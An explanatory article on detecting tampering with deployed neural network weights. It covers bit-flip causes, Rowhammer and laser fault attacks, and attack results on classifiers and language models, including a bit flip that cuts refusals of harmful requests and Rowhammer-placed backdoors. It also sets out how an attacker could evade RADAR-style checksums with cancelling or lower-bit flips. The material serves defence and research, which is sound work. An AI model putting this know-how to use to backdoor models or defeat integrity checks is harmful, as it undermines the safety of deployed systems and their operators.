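# Checksums and integrity checks on neural network layers: detecting tampering in deployed models

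## What is being checked, and what could change it?

In a layer integrity check, a device verifies that the stored numbers of its neural network are still the ones its developers approved. Developers measure a network's accuracy or safety before they ship it, and their results apply to the exact numbers they tested. The device may then run for years in a car, a medical pump or an aircraft, where memory faults or attackers can change those numbers. Such changes often show no outward sign, because the altered network still produces an answer for every input.

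### Layers and 8-bit weights

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which mostly multiplies its input by a stored table of numbers, the weights. Each row of the table produces one output. The processor multiplies every input by the matching weight in the row and adds up the products, often with another stored number, the bias. For example, a row with the weights 5, −3 and 12 and the inputs 20, 10 and 4 gives 100 − 30 + 48 = 118. A simple function is then applied, commonly one that turns negative results into zero, and the result becomes an input of the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then determine what the network computes. Modern networks often have millions or billions of weights, as Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, and these multiply-and-add steps account for most of the computation in running a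 network.

Developers usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that spans roughly 10<sup>−38</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup>. Few small devices have the resources to keep this format. Many of them run on a microcontroller, a complete computer on one low-power chip. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) reports that such chips have tens to hundreds of kilobytes of fast working memory (SRAM) and a few megabytes of flash, which keeps its contents without power. Developers therefore quantize the network: they round each weight to an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127. This cuts the memory to a quarter and, by the figures of Abushahla and colleagues, the energy of each multiply-and-add by a factor of about twenty. Often a network fits on the chip only if it is quantized. *te-comp* (2026), which describes a compiler for microcontrollers, covers image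 networks of up to 1.73 million weights. The largest fits into 2 MB of flash at one byte per weight but would need 6.9 MB at four bytes.

The loss in accuracy from quantization can be small. In *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) stayed within 1% of the floating-point result on every vision, speech and language network they studied. The device also stores a scale factor, which is needed to recover the size of a weight from its integer. In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), each stored integer *q* represents the real number *s*(*q* − *z*), where *s* is a scale and *z* is an offset, and the biases are typically 32-bit integers. A check that covers only the weight table does not detect changes to the scales and biases stored beside it in memory.

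Signed integers are usually written in two's complement, where the eight bits of a weight have the values −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the top bit, which is the sign bit, gives 10000101, or −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. With a scale of 0.02 and no offset, this changes the weight from 0.10 to −2.46. In the row above, the output falls from 118 to −2,442, which the function after the layer turns into zero. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change the weight only from 5 to 4 and the output from 118 to 98.

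Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, give the general rule that flipping bit *j*, counted from zero at the low end, changes the weight by 2<sup>*j*</sup>. For the sign bit, which many papers call the most significant bit, the change is 128, half the range. The direction depends on the bit's old value. For example, flipping the sign bit of −3 (11111101) from 1 to 0 raises the weight to 125.

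### The path of the weights through a device

Training produces a model file that contains the weights. For a microcontroller, a build tool commonly converts this file into constant arrays in the device's program and places them in flash, as the compiler in *te-comp* does. Where the processor then reads the weights from depends on the size of the model. *An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research device that records from and stimulates nerve tissue. Its processor reads the weights of a small model directly from flash on the chip. A larger model is stored in external flash. At start-up, the device copies that model's weights into external main memory, and the processor reads only the copy from then on.

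Bigger systems also use the second route. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) assume a network of megabytes to gigabytes stored in DRAM, a computer's ordinary main memory, with the weights passing through an on-chip cache on their way to the arithmetic unit. A change at one stage leaves the earlier copies intact, so a check that reads only an earlier copy will miss it.

| Stage | How a change can happen there | How long it lasts |
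|---|---|---|
| Model file or update | Someone edits or replaces the file | Until the next installation |
| Flash | Software rewrites it; ageing, radiation or an induced fault alters cells | Until something rewrites the flash |
| Transfer out of flash | An induced fault alters bits on the way | One read, or as long as the copy in main memory |
| Main memory | Radiation, defective cells, Rowhammer, or software with write access | Until the next reload; a defective cell stays defective |
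| On-chip memory and registers | Radiation or an induced fault | Until new data overwrites the old |
| Arithmetic unit | A defective circuit or an induced fault gives a wrong result from correct weights | One calculation, or every calculation that uses the defect |

It is easy to overlook that weights can be altered as they are read from memory. Experiments described in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) used a laser on the flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller to force individual bits to 1 during a read. The fault was transient and left the contents of the flash cells unchanged, so a check that reads the same flash a moment later finds nothing wrong.

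### Four causes of change

**Random memory errors** can occur without an attacker. Rahaman and colleagues list low supply voltage, ageing and radiation among the causes. Such errors can be dangerous in safety-critical computers. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without any command, reportedly injuring at least 15 passengers. Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft after its investigators ruled out every scenario except radiation flipping a bit in a flight control computer. The company spoke of intense solar radiation, but *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, notes that no solar particle storm was in progress that day and considers a cosmic ray more likely.

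According to the same account, aircraft memory had around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the strong solar storm of 11 November 2025. At that rate, a one-megabyte model would have one bit flip about every 17 hours. Radiation doses at cruising altitude were then nearly ten times the normal level, so if errors rise in proportion to dose, the same model would have roughly one flip in an ordinary week in the air.

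On the ground, worn or defective memory may flip more bits than particles do. In a March 2026 post, the Mozilla engineer Gabriele Svelto reported that about 25,000 of some 470,000 weekly crash reports from the Firefox browser showed signs of a flipped bit. A short memory test on users' machines found one hardware fault for every two such crashes. The sample overrepresents faulty machines, since they crash more often. But it also misses some flips, because the detection rule is conservative and flips that don't cause a crash aren't reported. A flip in a model weight usually wouldn't cause a crash.

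**Faulty processors** can produce wrong results from correct data. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines silent data corruption as an incorrect result caused by a hardware fault, without any exception or error signal. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) distinguishes temporary faults, often caused by particle strikes, from permanent chip defects, which may show only intermittently. Most of the recent evidence comes from data centres, where the Gemini team estimated that silent data corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. A single small device will have these errors far less often, though a defective one can repeat its error indefinitely.

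These errors also look different from memory errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports on more than three million simulator hours of injecting faults into the circuits of a graphics processor (GPU). Most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, and other errors turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number. A check of the stored weights detects none of these errors, because the weights are correct.

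Attackers can use **Rowhammer and physical fault injection** to produce similar faults on purpose. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Rowhammer flips bits by reading neighbouring rows very often, which disturbs the charge in the row between them. The attacker only needs to run software on the machine and does not have to write to the victim's memory. The problem persists in newer hardware. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites demonstrations on GPU memory in 2025 and on DDR5 main memory in 2026.

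Physical fault injection requires access to the device. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, list the main methods as disturbing the power supply or the clock, an electromagnetic pulse, and a laser, none of which requires a change to the software. Voltage and clock disturbances often affect the entire system, according to the introductory survey *SoK* (2025), whereas a laser can reach a small chosen area. In earlier attacks that Hommes and colleagues review, faults altered weights in flash or while the processor was loading them. Faults also made the processor skip instructions, which corrupts the result without changing the weights.

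**Software that replaces or edits the weights** is the most ordinary cause and can make the largest change. Sometimes the designers provide a way to replace the weights. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes a camera device that looks for a weight file on a removable memory card each time it starts and, if it finds one, uses it instead of the weights in the program. This lets users retrain the device in the field, but without a further check it also lets anyone who can insert a card substitute another network. The substitute file may contain no errors, so distinguishing it from a legitimate update requires a record of which weights the developers approved.

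### The common pattern of a check

That record is the reference value, a checksum, hash or tag that the developers compute from the approved model and keep for comparison. IETF's *RFC 9334*, an internet standards document on proving a device's state to a remote party, gives the synonyms "known-good values" and "golden measurements"; papers on neural networks often write "golden signature". In the RFC's scheme, the manufacturer typically supplies the values and a separate verifier makes the comparison, but on a small device one chip often has to check itself.

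Nearly all the methods follow the same procedure. The developers compute a short reference value from the approved layer and store it safely. The running device recomputes the value from the weights it holds, compares the two, and responds if they differ, for instance by halting or loading a clean copy. If the method is plain addition, the reference value for the row above is 5 − 3 + 12 = 14. After the sign-bit flip, the device computes −123 − 3 + 12 = −114, which doesn't match, so the check detects the change. Checks on a layer's output apply the same comparison to its results. A check's coverage is the share of possible changes it detects, under a stated assumption about which changes occur.

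The sum in this example is a checksum, a short value computed from data so that most accidental changes alter it. A hash maps data of any length to a short value of fixed length, and a cryptographic hash also makes it infeasible to find other data with the same value. Neither checksums nor hashes involve a secret, so an attacker who can overwrite both the weights and the reference value can compute a new reference value to match.

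A message authentication code (MAC) is computed with a secret key. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its glossary as a cryptographic checksum that detects both accidental and intentional modifications. NIST adds that nobody without the key should be able to compute the code for new data, even after seeing the codes of other messages.

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits to each stored word so that the hardware can detect or repair a limited number of flipped bits. A common version repairs one and detects two. This suits random memory errors, but it does little against software that writes new weights, because the memory hardware computes new extra bits for any data written. ECC also doesn't fully protect against deliberate flips. *GPUThor* (2026) presents a Rowhammer attack on GPUs whose memory has ECC.

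The hardest condition to meet in the procedure is storing the reference value safely. The reference value, any key and the code or circuit that compares must all lie inside a trust boundary, which encloses the parts of a device that the attacker is assumed unable to change. Li and colleagues keep their reference values in on-chip SRAM and assume that the attacker can reach neither that memory nor the core of the operating system. Rahaman and colleagues' boundary encloses a small checking circuit, the switch that controls its clock and the secret number from which it derives its key. A trust boundary holds only for a particular attacker. On-chip SRAM is reasonably safe from Rowhammer, which works on DRAM, but *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* calls the SRAM cell a well-known target for lasers.

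### Start-up checks and checks in operation

Many devices verify their software only when they start. For the larger models on Liang and colleagues' device, a start-up check of the external flash would verify only the stored file. The device then copies the model into main memory, and the processor works from that copy until someone restarts the device, perhaps weeks later. A bit flip in main memory an hour after start-up affects every later calculation that uses that weight, but the flash would still pass the same check. Checking the copy at start-up instead would catch copying errors but would still miss later changes.

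Runtime assurance means monitoring a system in operation and switching to a safe fallback when a monitor raises an alarm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual parts as a primary controller that nobody has been able to verify fully, a monitor, and a simpler backup controller. In the paper's opening example, from May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up. That system's monitor tracked the aircraft's motion. A layer integrity check can serve as another monitor in a runtime assurance system. It checks the stored network and may raise the alarm before a changed weight affects any output.

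An integrity check can detect weights altered at run time only if it runs often enough. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded periodic checks by altering weights at run time, so they check each batch of weights as it arrives for use. Rahaman and colleagues place their circuit on the connection between weight memory and the arithmetic unit for the same reason. This leaves only a short gap between the check and the multiplication.

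## How much harm can a few changed bits do?

The harm depends far more on which bits change than on how many. Flipping ten chosen bits can reduce the accuracy of an image classifier with about 90 million weight bits to that of random guessing, while flipping a hundred random bits in the same network hardly lowers its accuracy.

### Chosen flips and random flips

Rakin, He and Fan published the best-known method of choosing which bits to flip in 2019. It picks bits one at a time, using gradients, which measure how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in each weight, to find the flip that raises the error most. Li and colleagues applied it to two image classifiers with 8-bit weights. The accuracy of ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, fell from about 70% to 5.7% after five flips and to 0.18% after ten. Random guessing would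 give 0.1%. The accuracy of the smaller ResNet-20, which has ten categories, fell from 90% to 41% after five flips and to 18% after ten. The attacker in these experiments knows every weight and has some data similar to the training data.

For comparison, Li and colleagues cite the 2019 finding that 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and they consider random flipping too weak to count as an attack. Newer results are mostly similar. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped up to 64 random bits in each of ten networks, and the median accuracy of most of them hardly changed. But the random flips reduced four language models to guessing level in up to 12.5% of runs, and DS-CNN, a speech-command network with only 22,600 parameters, in 33.4%. Radiation would take years to flip 64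 bits in a network of that size, which would have about one flip a month at the storm-peak rate for aircraft memory given in the previous section. Defective memory could do it sooner.

### Where the chosen flips fall

Li and colleagues repeated the search 100 times on each network, with ten flips each time, and counted where the flips fell.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bit, from 1 to 0 | 666 | 897 |
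| Sign bit, from 0 to 1 | 334 | 16 |
| Any other bit | 0 | 87 |
| Weight between −32 and 32 before the flip | 844 of 1,000 | 936 of 979 counted |

Nearly all the flips hit the sign bit. Li and colleagues write that the search always picks this bit, but their own count for ResNet-18 has 87 exceptions. Most of the flipped weights were small, because flipping the sign bit of a weight near zero moves it almost to the end of the range, as with the −3 that became 125 in the previous section. A large positive weight can produce a large output that passes on to the next layer, while a large negative weight tends to produce a negative output, which the function after the layer turns into zero. This may be why the search on ResNet-18 made so many more flips from 1 to 0, which turn negative weights positive, than from 0 to 1.

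The flips were also scattered. When Li and colleagues divided the weights into small groups, few groups contained more than one flip, though the share that did rose steeply with group size. A check that takes little compute can therefore concentrate on sign bits and small groups. But the counts come from one search, by an attacker trying to make as few flips as possible. An attacker who expects a check on sign bits can instead flip the next bit down, which changes a weight by 64, and make more flips to compensate.

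### Language models

A few flipped bits can also disable a language model, even though it has hundreds of times more weights than these classifiers. *AttentionBreaker* (2025) found that three flips in an 8-bit Llama 3 model with eight billion weights lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 67.3% to 0. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model had stopped giving usable answers, which a user would notice at once.

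In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for bit flips that a user would not notice. Their search favours flips that lower the probability of the words carrying the correct answer, and penalises unnatural text. Fifty flips in an 8-bit Llama 3.1 model cut its score on a set of school maths problems from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o's rating of how natural the answers read fell only from 66 to 61 out of 100. A monitor that looks for gibberish would miss this attack. A check of the stored weights could still detect it, since in 8-bit models the attack always flips the sign bit.

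Attackers can also target something other than accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, in which flipping three bits in a Llama 2 model reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 86%, while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. In *BitHydra* (2025), flipping one to four bits made the model generate output of the maximum length for more than 90% of prompts, which uses more time and power.

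*SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy on several language models after a single bit flip, with critical bits in many layers and types of parameter. *TFL* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the affected families. But one flip is not always enough. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped the 64 most promising bits from each of five selection methods, one at a time and in software only. On Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits selected by AttentionBreaker's method reduced accuracy by at least half. On Gemma-2-2B, none of that method's 64 bits reduced accuracy by even a tenth. In 320 tests on Gemma, the five methods together found only three bits that halved its accuracy.

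Wang and colleagues suspect that the difference is related to a few unusually large intermediate values in some models, but have not tested this. They also found that an attacker can pick a damaging bit in a public language model and flip the same bit to damage an image-and-text model built on it, without searching again. Developers who build on public weights therefore can't rely on keeping their own version secret to protect it.

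### Backdoors placed by Rowhammer

A backdoor makes a network misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Operators may therefore never notice it, though they will soon notice a network that gets everything wrong. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) used real Rowhammer flips to place backdoors on a desktop computer, with DDR4 memory modules from three manufacturers. Their attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine, knows the network's weights and has measured in advance which memory cells flip.

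After the bit flips, about 90% of pictures with the trigger were classified as the attacker's chosen category. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 93% before the attack. Part of the attack's success is due to the trigger itself, a patch covering about a tenth of the picture. On one module, the patch alone worked 62% of the time against an unaltered 8-bit ResNet-20, and the flips raised this to 95%.

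The flips in these experiments differ from the pattern Li and colleagues found. Rowhammer flips whichever memory cells are weak, including some the attacker did not want to flip. Earlier attacks treated the extra flips as noise and often failed on a different memory module. Roy and colleagues instead count every flip a stretch of memory will produce and choose which part of the model to place there. Their 8-bit networks received between 70 and 434 flips, averaging roughly 4 to 20 per page of 4,096 weights. A check designed for ten isolated sign-bit flips would face many more flips, closer together and in other bit positions.

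The backdoor exists only in main memory. Reloading the model from disk removes it, so an auditor who loads a fresh copy finds a clean network.

Roy and colleagues also tried keeping the model out of memory pages with known weak cells, a defence that needs no integrity check. On the module where they tested it, the attack's success rate fell back to that of the patch alone. But the weak pages made up between 7% and 61% of the memory, depending on the module, and few small devices have that much to spare.

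### Attacks without knowledge of the weights

The attacks described so far use the weights to compute which bits to flip, so keeping the weights secret would stop them. It would not stop the attack that Abumandour and colleagues published in November 2026, which requires knowing only the architecture, meaning the types and sizes of the layers.

The attack exploits the few numbers that quantization leaves at high precision. In image networks these are mainly the 32-bit biases, and in language models they are mainly the weights of the normalization steps, which rescale values between layers. Flipping a bit in a 32-bit number can do far more damage than flipping one in an 8-bit number. The example row in the previous section has a correct output of 118. If that row had a 32-bit bias, flipping any one of 25 of the bias's bits would change the output by more than 118 for every input. In ResNet-18,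 flipping one random bit in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero.

The attacker therefore doesn't have to pick particular bits. Random flips within the high-precision numbers reduced all ten networks to the accuracy of guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. Retraining the model on new data doesn't change the targets, because they depend on the number format, not the values.

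Being able to use any bit of the biases also makes the attack easier to carry out. A gigabyte of memory contains about 262,000 pages, so an attacker who needs to flip one exact position within a page has about 262,000 chances to find a suitable weak cell. If one cell in 100 million is weak, the probability of success is about 0.26%. An earlier attack needed 28 exact bits on average, which makes its probability of success practically zero. On the same memory, an attacker who can use any bit of the biases has at least a 94.8% chance of landing a flip. In simulations with limited numbers of weak cells, the 2019 search never reduced any of six networks to the accuracy of random guessing. Real memory may therefore not allow the worst case of ten perfectly chosen flips.

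Abumandour and colleagues then ran their attack on a server with DDR4 memory, where about 37 per million of the cells they examined were weak. The attack took about half a minute, and the median accuracy of all ten networks ended within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. In the six image and speech networks, the 8-bit weights hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so extending a check from those weights to all the other parameters adds about a tenth to the data at most.

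### Graphics cards and memory with ECC

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) extended Rowhammer to the memory of graphics cards. The attack flipped eight bits across four banks, or sections, of memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. One flip cut an image network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and all five networks tested fell below 1%. These networks used 16-bit floating-point weights, where flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a weight by 65,536. No bit in an 8-bit integer weight has such an effect.

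All eight flips were single errors, which ECC can repair. In response, NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. In a July 2025 notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company pointed out that the attack had succeeded only with system-level ECC switched off. Lin and colleagues report that ECC takes up 6.25% of this card's memory and reduces its speed by up to 10%.

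That defence held for about a year, until the same group published *GPUThor* in August 2026. GPUThor hammers the rows next to the target much harder than earlier attacks did. GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte, and GDDRHammer, the best attack in between, had produced 758. GPUThor produced 114,488 on the same model of card and 377,552 on an RTX A5000, not far below the 550,000 reached on ordinary DDR4 memory. It caused no flips on several other cards, including newer ones.

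The ECC on these cards is the common kind that corrects one flip and detects two. It protects each 16-byte block separately, which is 16 weights at 8 bits each. Three flips in a block can look like a single error in a different place, and the hardware then flips a fourth, correct bit and reports a successful repair. With ECC off, roughly 190,000 flips on four cards included 387 double flips and two triple flips within a block.

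The group then switched ECC on and hammered four banks of an A6000 for about a day each. They recorded 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, about one an hour, and one silent corruption. The Hacker News reports fewer, with 11 detected errors and one silent corruption from a single bank in one day. Each detected error stops all work on the card until someone resets it. Even after the hardware detects an error, programs can keep reading the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them.

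ECC still helps protect neural networks considerably. Ten scattered flips would almost always fall in ten different blocks, so the hardware would repair them all. To change weights silently, an attacker needs three weak cells within the same 16 bytes, and about four days of hammering the A6000 produced one such case. *GPUThor* used its errors to take over the host computer rather than to change weights, and an attacker with that much control no longer needs bit flips to change them.

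General news outlets covered the subject in October 2026. In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN on a demonstration by the company Eclypsium that attackers can make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers by hacking the hardware they run on. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) mentions misinformation and bypassed safeguards as possible results. Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware security, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. The papers on GPUHammer and GPUThor are stronger evidence for how many bit flips are needed and what conditions they require.

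### From servers to small devices

All the Rowhammer results above come from desktop computers, servers and workstation cards. How far they apply to a small device depends on its memory.

A given bit flip has the same effect on any chip, since the same wrong number gives the same wrong result. Small networks are no safer than large ones. Three of the networks that Abumandour and colleagues attacked are small enough for a microcontroller. Accuracy fell from 92% to 9% for the speech-command network, from 78% to 11% for a small image classifier, and from 85% to 50%, equivalent to random guessing, for a network that detects people in pictures. However, these networks were running in the server's DDR4 memory, not on a microcontroller.

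Whether an attacker can cause these flips depends partly on the device's hardware. Rowhammer needs DRAM, which many edge computers and phones have. Xu and colleagues note that such devices usually lack ECC and cite earlier Rowhammer attacks on mobile phones, although they ran their own experiments on data-centre GPUs. A microcontroller that keeps its weights in flash and SRAM has no DRAM to hammer. It also commonly runs a single program, so an attacker would first have to get code onto the device.

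The closest evidence for flash comes from the laser experiments described in the previous section, in which the laser could only force bits to 1 during a read. At least 897 in 1,000 of the flips that Li and colleagues counted on ResNet-18 changed a 1 to a 0. An attacker with such a laser would therefore have to search for a different set of bits, and would probably need more of them.

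## How does an additive checksum on a layer work?

An additive checksum sums a layer's weights and compares the total, or part of it, with a stored value. RADAR, which Li and colleagues published in 2021, is a clear example because it stores only two bits for each group of weights. They ruled out standard error-detecting codes because those take more storage. They designed the checksum around the attack they had measured, which flips a few scattered bits, nearly all of them sign bits.

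### Two bits per group

Before the device ships, the developers split each layer into groups of *G* weights. In the experiments *G* ranged from 4 to 1,024. They add up each group to get a sum *M* and keep two bits of it:

- *S*<sub>A</sub> = floor(*M*/256) mod 2
- *S*<sub>B</sub> = floor(*M*/128) mod 2

Floor means rounding down to a whole number, and mod 2 means the remainder after dividing by 2, so each bit is 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The two bits are neighbouring binary digits of *M*, so a circuit can read them without dividing. Together they form the group's signature, which is stored as its reference value. If a group's recomputed signature differs from the stored one, the group has changed, and the device sets its weights to zero.

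For example, a group of four weights might be 5, −12, 20 and 3, which add up to 16. The table shows how bit flips affect the signature.

| Change | *M* | *S*<sub>A</sub> | *S*<sub>B</sub> | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 0 | – |
| One sign bit: 5 becomes −123 | −112 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Two sign bits, same direction: 5 becomes −123, 20 becomes −108 | −240 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
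| Two sign bits, opposite directions: 5 becomes −123, −12 becomes 116 | 16 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Four sign bits, same direction, in a larger group that also adds up to 16 | −496 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The next bit down: 5 becomes 69 | 80 | 0 | 0 | No |

Together, the two bits record which of four bands *M* falls in. Each band is 128 wide, and the pattern repeats every 512. A sign-bit flip changes *M* by exactly 128, so it always moves *M* into a neighbouring band. The check therefore detects any odd number of sign-bit flips in a group, including a single flip. It also detects two flips in the same direction, because they move *M* by two bands. It misses sign-bit flips only if the numbers in each direction are equal or differ by a multiple of four.

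### Errors that cancel in a sum

Storing the whole sum would expose two of the three undetected changes in the table, the four flips in the same direction and the change from 5 to 69, because *M* is no longer 16 in either case. The opposite pair would still go undetected because it leaves the sum unchanged.

Ordinary checksums have another weakness that matters especially for neural networks. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall describe it in a 2015 report on choosing checksums for critical data, written for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. An ordinary 8-bit checksum adds up bytes and discards any carry out of the top bit. If the same lower bit flips in two bytes, the carry into the next bit often reveals the change. The carry from the top bit is lost, so the checksum shows only whether the number of flips in that position is odd or even.

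For two flips at random positions in 1,024 bits of data, the report gives a miss rate of 7.0%. Two random flips hit the same bit position one time in eight. They then cancel half the time in the seven lower positions and always in the top position, which gives 9/128, or 7.0%. But sign bits are always in the top position, so an ordinary 8-bit checksum misses every attack that flips two of them. RADAR detects some of these pairs by adding the weights in a wider number and keeping the carry, *S*<sub>A</sub>. It misses only the pairs in which the two bits flip in opposite directions.

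One way to catch opposite pairs of flips is to make the checksum depend on the position of each weight. Koopman (2023), in *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms*, describes Fletcher's 1982 method, which keeps a second total that sums the running values of the first. For the example group, the running values are 5, −7, 13 and 16, which add up to 27. After the opposite pair of flips, they are −123, −7, 13 and 16. The first total still ends at 16, but the second is now −101.

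With 8-bit totals, Fletcher's checksum detects any two flipped bits in up to 254 bytes of data. Koopman extends this to 3,276 bytes by processing 13 bytes at a time and choosing a better divisor for the remainders. This is a large gain against random errors, where two flips are far more common than three, but it helps much less against an attacker. Suppose four neighbouring weights are positive, negative, negative and positive. Flipping all four sign bits changes the intermediate values by −128, 0, +128 and 0, so both final totals are unchanged. An attacker who knows the method can look for groups of weights like this. Koopman calls checksums inherently insecure and intends them only for accidental corruption.

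### A secret key and interleaving

Li and colleagues keep the simple sum but hide from the attacker how the device computes it. Their first measure is masking. Each layer has a secret 16-bit key, whose bits determine whether the device adds or subtracts each weight. Suppose the device subtracts −12 and adds the other three weights. The approved group then sums to 5 + 12 + 20 + 3 = 40, which gives the signature 00. After the opposite pair of flips, the sum is −123 − 116 + 20 + 3 = −216, which gives the signature 10. The signatures differ, so the check detects the flips.

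Masking can also hide pairs that the unmasked check detects. If the key subtracted 20 instead of −12, the approved sum would be −24, and flipping the sign bits of 5 and 20 would leave it unchanged. With a random key, any even number of sign-bit flips in the same group has a one in two chance of cancelling, so masking doesn't lower the miss rate for random pairs. It does prevent an attacker from picking a pair that is certain to pass.

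The second measure, interleaving, makes it less likely that two flips share a group. The device groups weights that are a fixed distance apart instead of neighbouring weights. In a layer of 128 weights with a distance of 8, the first group consists of weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. Flips that lie close together then fall into different groups, where the check detects each one separately. The distance can be secret and differ from layer to layer.

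These secrets are weaker than a cryptographic key. Li and colleagues consider the 65,536 possible keys sufficient, but an attacker who wants to hide one pair of flips only has to guess whether those two weights have the same key bit. A 16-bit key is also too short for a group of 512 weights, so it has to repeat. If it starts again every 16 weights, opposite flips on two weights 16 places apart in a group cancel under every possible key. To exploit this, the attacker would have to know which weights form a group, so much of the protection depends on the interleaving distance. The experiments set that distance by a fixed rule published in the paper, *G* with an additional offset of 3, but a real device would need a random distance.

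### How many flips the check detects

Li and colleagues tested the check against the attack from the previous section, again with 100 rounds of ten flips on each of the two image classifiers. They counted how many of the ten flips fell in groups that the check flagged.

On ResNet-18, the check with interleaving detected about 9.5 of the ten flips on average, even with large groups. Group size had a clearer effect on ResNet-20. Without interleaving, the check detected nearly all ten flips with small groups but only about seven with groups of 64, because more flips shared a group. Interleaving recovered part of this loss.

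Cancelling probably explains few of the misses on ResNet-18. In its attack statistics, 87 of 1,000 flips were not in the sign bit. If the check missed half of those and detected all the others, it would find 95.7% of all flips, which is close to the measured figure.

The detection rate per flip understates how reliably the check catches an attack, because one flagged group is enough to raise an alarm. It matters more for the repair, because any flip the check misses stays in the network. To estimate how often a whole attack would go unnoticed, Li and colleagues simulated a small layer of 512 weights and flipped ten random sign bits in each of a million rounds. The check missed about 1 attack in 100,000 with groups of 32 weights and 1 in a million with groups of 16. The second figure comes from a single miss in the whole simulation, so it is only a rough estimate.

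The rates are so low because the attack goes unnoticed only if every affected group contains an even number of flips that cancel out. A real network has many more groups (more than 22,000 in ResNet-18 with *G* = 512), so random flips would rarely fall in the same group.

An attack that flips fewer bits gives the checksum fewer chances to detect it. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 by 99.8% with two sign-bit flips, chosen without any data, mainly by looking for large weights in the early layers. The networks used 32-bit floating-point weights, where flipping the sign bit negates the weight, so RADAR's arithmetic does not apply directly. But in an 8-bit network, two sign-bit flips would escape RADAR only if they fell in the same group, and then only half the time.

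### Attackers who know about the check

Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows that the device uses a checksum on sign bits but does not know the key or the interleaving distance. This attacker has two obvious options.

An attacker can try to evade the checksum by adding flips that cancel the first ones. In a test on ResNet-20, the attacker made the usual ten flips and ten more, chosen so that each group would contain flips in both directions. Without interleaving, detection dropped sharply. With interleaving, it stayed close to the level for the ordinary attack, because the two flips in a pair usually fell in different groups. Even if the attacker discovered the interleaving distance, each pair would have only a 50% chance of cancelling under masking, provided the key treats the two weights independently. The chance that ten pairs in ten separate groups all cancel would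 be about 1 in 1,000.

An attacker can also leave the sign bits alone and flip the next bit down, but then needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20. To counter this, Li and colleagues offer a three-bit signature, which adds floor(*M*/64) mod 2. In the example, changing 5 to 69 moves *M* from 16 to 80 and the third bit from 0 to 1, so the check now detects the change. Li and colleagues write that this version detects attacks on the second-highest bit but give no detection rate. The three-bit check can still miss flips of the third-highest bit. Changing 5 to 37 raises *M* only to 48, and all three bits stay at 0. Covering each further bit position requires storing another bit per group.

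The two-bit signature may work better against this attacker than the example suggests. A smaller change still alters the signature if it moves *M* across a boundary between two bands. If *M* is equally likely to lie anywhere within its band, a change of 64 crosses a boundary half the time, a change of 32 a quarter of the time, and a change of 1 once in 128 times. Rahaman and colleagues measured the same halving in one of their designs, which also reacts only when a value crosses a boundary. It detected every flip of the second-highest bit and half the flips of the bit below.

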